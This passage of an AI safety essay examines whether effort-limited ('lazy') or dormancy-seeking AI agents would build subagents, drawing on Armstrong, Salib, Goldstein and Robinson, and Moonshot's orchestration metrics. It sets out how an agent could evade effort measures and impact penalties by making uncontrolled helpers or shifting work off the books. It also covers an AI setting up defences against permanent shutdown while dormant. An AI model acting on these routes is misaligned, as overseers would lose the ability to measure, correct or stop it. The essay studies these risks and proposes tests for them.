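In most cases, though, a satisficer is indifferent between plans that reach its target. Armstrong's inequality shows that becoming a maximiser would be one such plan. A satisficer with the 1,000 tasks might equally do them unaided, acquire servers or make a helper. An agent that minimises effort would prefer the helper, because these plans take 5,000, 3,400 and 1,600 units of effort respectively. Armstrong also argues from what is easier, but his definition of a satisficer doesn't mention effort.

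If a lazy AI counts all its steps as effort, including future ones, it should build a helper rather than cure its own laziness, because the cure would lead it to take more steps. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, think a lazy AI wouldn't mind curing its own laziness, "as long as there's a sufficiently lazy way to do so". That reasoning fits a person who finds work unpleasant, because a pill that made work enjoyable would save them effort.

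Armstrong's 2015 post *The subagent problem is really hard* discusses helpers, or subagents. If developers tell an AI to achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles, it can use those cycles to create a subagent with no such limit. Limits on energy have the same weakness. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, he calls the creation of a powerful subagent "in a sense, the ultimate convergent instrumental goal", because it would serve many aims.

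### Whether developers could make an AI lazy

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could make a very capable AI reliably lazy. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine a large international project that trains an AI on practice problems and penalises it for doing too much or persisting too long. They predict that this would produce only a "surface patch". The AI would act lazily in familiar situations, but would no longer be lazy by the time developers had made it capable enough to cure cancer.

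Their main reason is that planning that pushes towards a goal has a simpler and more stable structure than planning that pushes only a little, without trying to get the amount exactly right or building anything else to push harder. They present this as a lesson from past research, not as a proof. Wang and Xu's failed attempt to teach a fairly small model to wait before making tools is weak evidence for their view, since a superintelligent AI might be easier or harder to train this way.

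If they are right, the hand-over argument may never matter, because there would be no truly lazy AI to build the helper.

*Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* argues that lazy AI would be less profitable. It bases this partly on experience, noting that when models acted a bit lazy, AI companies retrained them to push harder, and it predicts that difficult work such as developing medical cures will require still more initiative. This is convincing about an AI that leaves work undone, but less convincing about one that does the whole job in fewer steps, because companies pay for computation and already penalise long answers. The second kind of AI would be profitable, and it might also hand its work to a helper.

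### What a helper costs its maker

The agent has to explain the work and check the results, which can cancel the effort saved. If checking takes three units per task instead of one, using the helper takes 600 + 3,000 = 3,600 units, and the agent does better with its two servers. Checking should take less effort as helpers become more reliable, but an agent that nobody penalises for bad results has no reason to check.

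Programmers who use AI agents already meet this problem. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues that a good orchestrator, an agent that divides work among subagents, needs explicit rules for when and how to delegate. He sees the main benefit of a subagent as keeping material out of the orchestrator's context, the text it has to take into account at every step. Garg calls this work exploratory and draws on a single incident, but it suggests a reason to delegate that has little to do with avoiding work.

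A helper with different aims could also be dangerous to its maker. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI that creates a more capable AI faces the same problem people do. In one of Salib's examples, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on. An exact copy may not help. If the first AI's goal is to maximise the metal it bends itself, the copy's goal will be to maximise the metal the copy bends, and the two become rivals.

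A lazy agent would gain little by copying itself, because the copy would also want to minimise its own effort and would try to hand the work back or make a helper of its own. The agent therefore needs a helper with suitably different aims, which is harder to make than a copy.

A lazy agent, however, has less to lose than Salib's paperclip maker, which can't carry out its plans if a rival takes all the steel. If nobody penalises the lazy agent for failure, it loses nothing by being taken apart, because that would also end its work. It needs to fear only a helper that creates more work for it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the helper will leave a mess that takes its maker 10,000 units of effort to clear up. This raises the expected effort of using the helper by 2,000 units, to 3,600, so the agent keeps to its servers. A penalty for unfinished tasks would make the agent more cautious about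 unreliable helpers.

Salib accepts that some AIs would go ahead and improve themselves. The outcome depends on the order in which an AI becomes able to improve itself, to recognise the danger and to align its successor, meaning to give it the aims the AI wants it to have. In three of the six possible orders, the AI improves itself as far as it can without pausing, because it can align its successors before the danger would have stopped it. Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognise the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and solve alignment last, in which case it would wait.

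This is plausible if harder abilities arrive later, but recognising a danger doesn't always stop someone from creating it. For example, many people who fear advanced AI are building it. Salib suggests that competition may explain this, and that AIs might cooperate better than people do.

### Counting the helper's work

Developers could try to remove the incentive by counting all the work done on the agent's behalf. If the helper spends 20 units on each task, the plan's total rises from 1,600 units under the narrow measure to 1,600 + 20,000 = 21,600 under the wider one, so the agent would do the tasks with its servers instead. If the helper needed only 1.5 units per task, the wider total would be 3,100 and the agent would still use it. The wider measure would therefore discourage the agent from using helpers that do a lot of work per task, but not efficient ones.

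Some developers already include helpers when they measure an agent's work, though for a different purpose. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, to direct up to 100 subagents at once. Moonshot measures the work in "critical steps". At each stage it adds the main agent's steps to those of whichever subagent takes the most:

critical steps = Σ(main agent's steps + most steps by any one subagent).

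Suppose the main agent takes three steps and four subagents take 9, 10, 12 and 40. The agents take 74 steps in total, but the critical steps are 3 + 40 = 43. If the main agent starts 96 more subagents that each take 40 steps, the total rises to 3,914 and the critical steps remain 43. Counting critical steps makes sense for Moonshot, which wanted to reduce the time users wait, but it would do little to stop an agent from putting others to work.

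*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a paper on training agents to share out research tasks, discusses a related problem. One measure of such a system is its speed-up, which is the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it takes in parallel. In the example, the speed-up is 74/43, or about 1.7. The 96 extra subagents raise it to 3,914/43, or about 91, although the answer arrives no sooner. The paper therefore also reports the total number of tokens and the quality of the answers.

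Adding up tokens works as long as every helper runs on the developers' own computers. A full measure would also have to include the helpers' helpers, programs left running after the task ends, services the agent buys from other companies, and work it persuades people to do. If any of these is left out, the agent can lower its measured effort by moving work there. For example, if the measure covers the first helper but not a second one, the first can use 0.2 units per task to pass the work on. The plan then appears to take 1,800 units because the second helper's work isn't counted. Similarly, if the user's work isn't counted, the agent can lower its measured effort by handing the task back to the user.

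Developers could also count too much computation as the agent's effort. If they included everything running in a data centre, the agent could improve its score by stopping other people's jobs. They would have to count only the computation that would not have happened without the agent, which they can only estimate.

Armstrong's 2020 post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how an agent might avoid a penalty by giving up control. In his example, a robot wants to press a blue button but loses points for getting into a position from which it could quickly press a red one. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take a longer route. It can instead build a second robot and send that down the short corridor. The penalty would still apply if the first robot could order the second to press the red button, so the first does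 better if the second won't obey such an order.

That penalty concerns what the robot could do, not how hard it works, but an effort measure that counted only the helpers under an agent's control would create the same incentive. A helper that nobody controls is the worst kind. Counting independent helpers as well requires defining "helper". Armstrong points out that the second robot could be as simple as a boulder that the first one sets rolling, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder would do if it decided to turn.

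### Finishing and staying dormant

Another proposal, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name "lazy AI", rewards an AI for finishing a task well enough and then doing nothing. At each moment, the AI receives a reward of 1 if it is passive and the task is complete, and 0 otherwise. It needs a person's permission to do anything more.

This is not quite laziness, because the AI isn't penalised for the work itself before the task is complete. Suppose it can earn one point an hour for 1,000 hours, but nothing until the task is complete. If it finishes in ten hours and then rests, it earns 990 points. If it instead builds a helper in the first hour and the helper finishes at the end of the tenth, it still earns 990. The design therefore removes the usual motive for handing over work.

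The AI would still have other reasons to build a helper. A faster helper that finished in four hours would raise the reward to 996. A helper could also guard the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will alter the finished file so that it fails its check for the last 500 hours, and that the AI couldn't get permission to repair it. The expected loss is 50 points. An AI that could make a guard in an hour would gain by doing so before going to sleep, because the formula counts the AI as passive even while its helper is busy.

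In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI the sole final goal of being shut down. They warn that an AI seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently while it was "asleep". An AI seeking permanent shutdown would have less reason to do this. An AI that seeks dormancy is therefore the more worrying kind, because dormancy is temporary. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that even an AI that wanted to be shut down might first create other powerful AIs to make sure it succeeded. As a partial remedy, Conitzer proposes a quick and reliable off switch that any dangerously capable AI could easily reach, so that it would gain little from elaborate preparations.

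Under the dormancy proposal, the AI must not alter itself or other systems while it rests. Developers could extend this by withholding the reward until every program the AI has started is passive too. On a closed computer, this is much easier to check than total effort, because developers only have to see whether anything is still running. Once the AI can use the internet or ask people for favours, developers again have to decide what counts as a helper.

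### What today's agents could show

Agents start subagents every day, but this is poor evidence that they want to avoid work, because developers often train or instruct them to do it. Moonshot found that its orchestrator tended towards "serial collapse", doing everything itself although it could have used subagents. The company had to reward it for starting them. That reward could lead it to start many subagents without dividing the task sensibly, so Moonshot also rewarded it for subtasks that the subagents finished. Moonshot reduced both rewards to zero during training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the next version, K2.6, can direct up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps.

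In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a coding agent could start a partner but never did, and the researchers concluded that a supervising program should arrange the parallel work instead. This result comes from one agent on one project. Like the serial collapse, it suggests that current agents do not reliably hand over work on their own, though neither agent had a clear reason to save its own steps.

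A fairer test would give an agent such a reason. Researchers could offer it a series of similar tasks and a helper that takes a known number of steps to set up. In one version, only the agent's steps would lower its score, while in the other, the helper's steps would lower it equally. The helper would have to work as well and as fast as the agent, and the agent would need enough room in its context to do everything itself. If the agent used the helper much more in the first version, and mainly when many tasks remained, that would be good evidence that it was saving its own effort over time.

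The same set-up could test whether an agent's other aims stop it from making a helper. The user might forbid helpers, or the agent might learn that the helper tends to exceed its permissions. Researchers could then increase the number of steps the helper saves and see whether the agent still refuses to make one. They could also measure how much work it takes an agent to specify and check a helper, which would show how often making one is the easier option. It would be much harder to test whether an agent would build a helper far more capable than itself, and an experiment that let it try would need very good containment.
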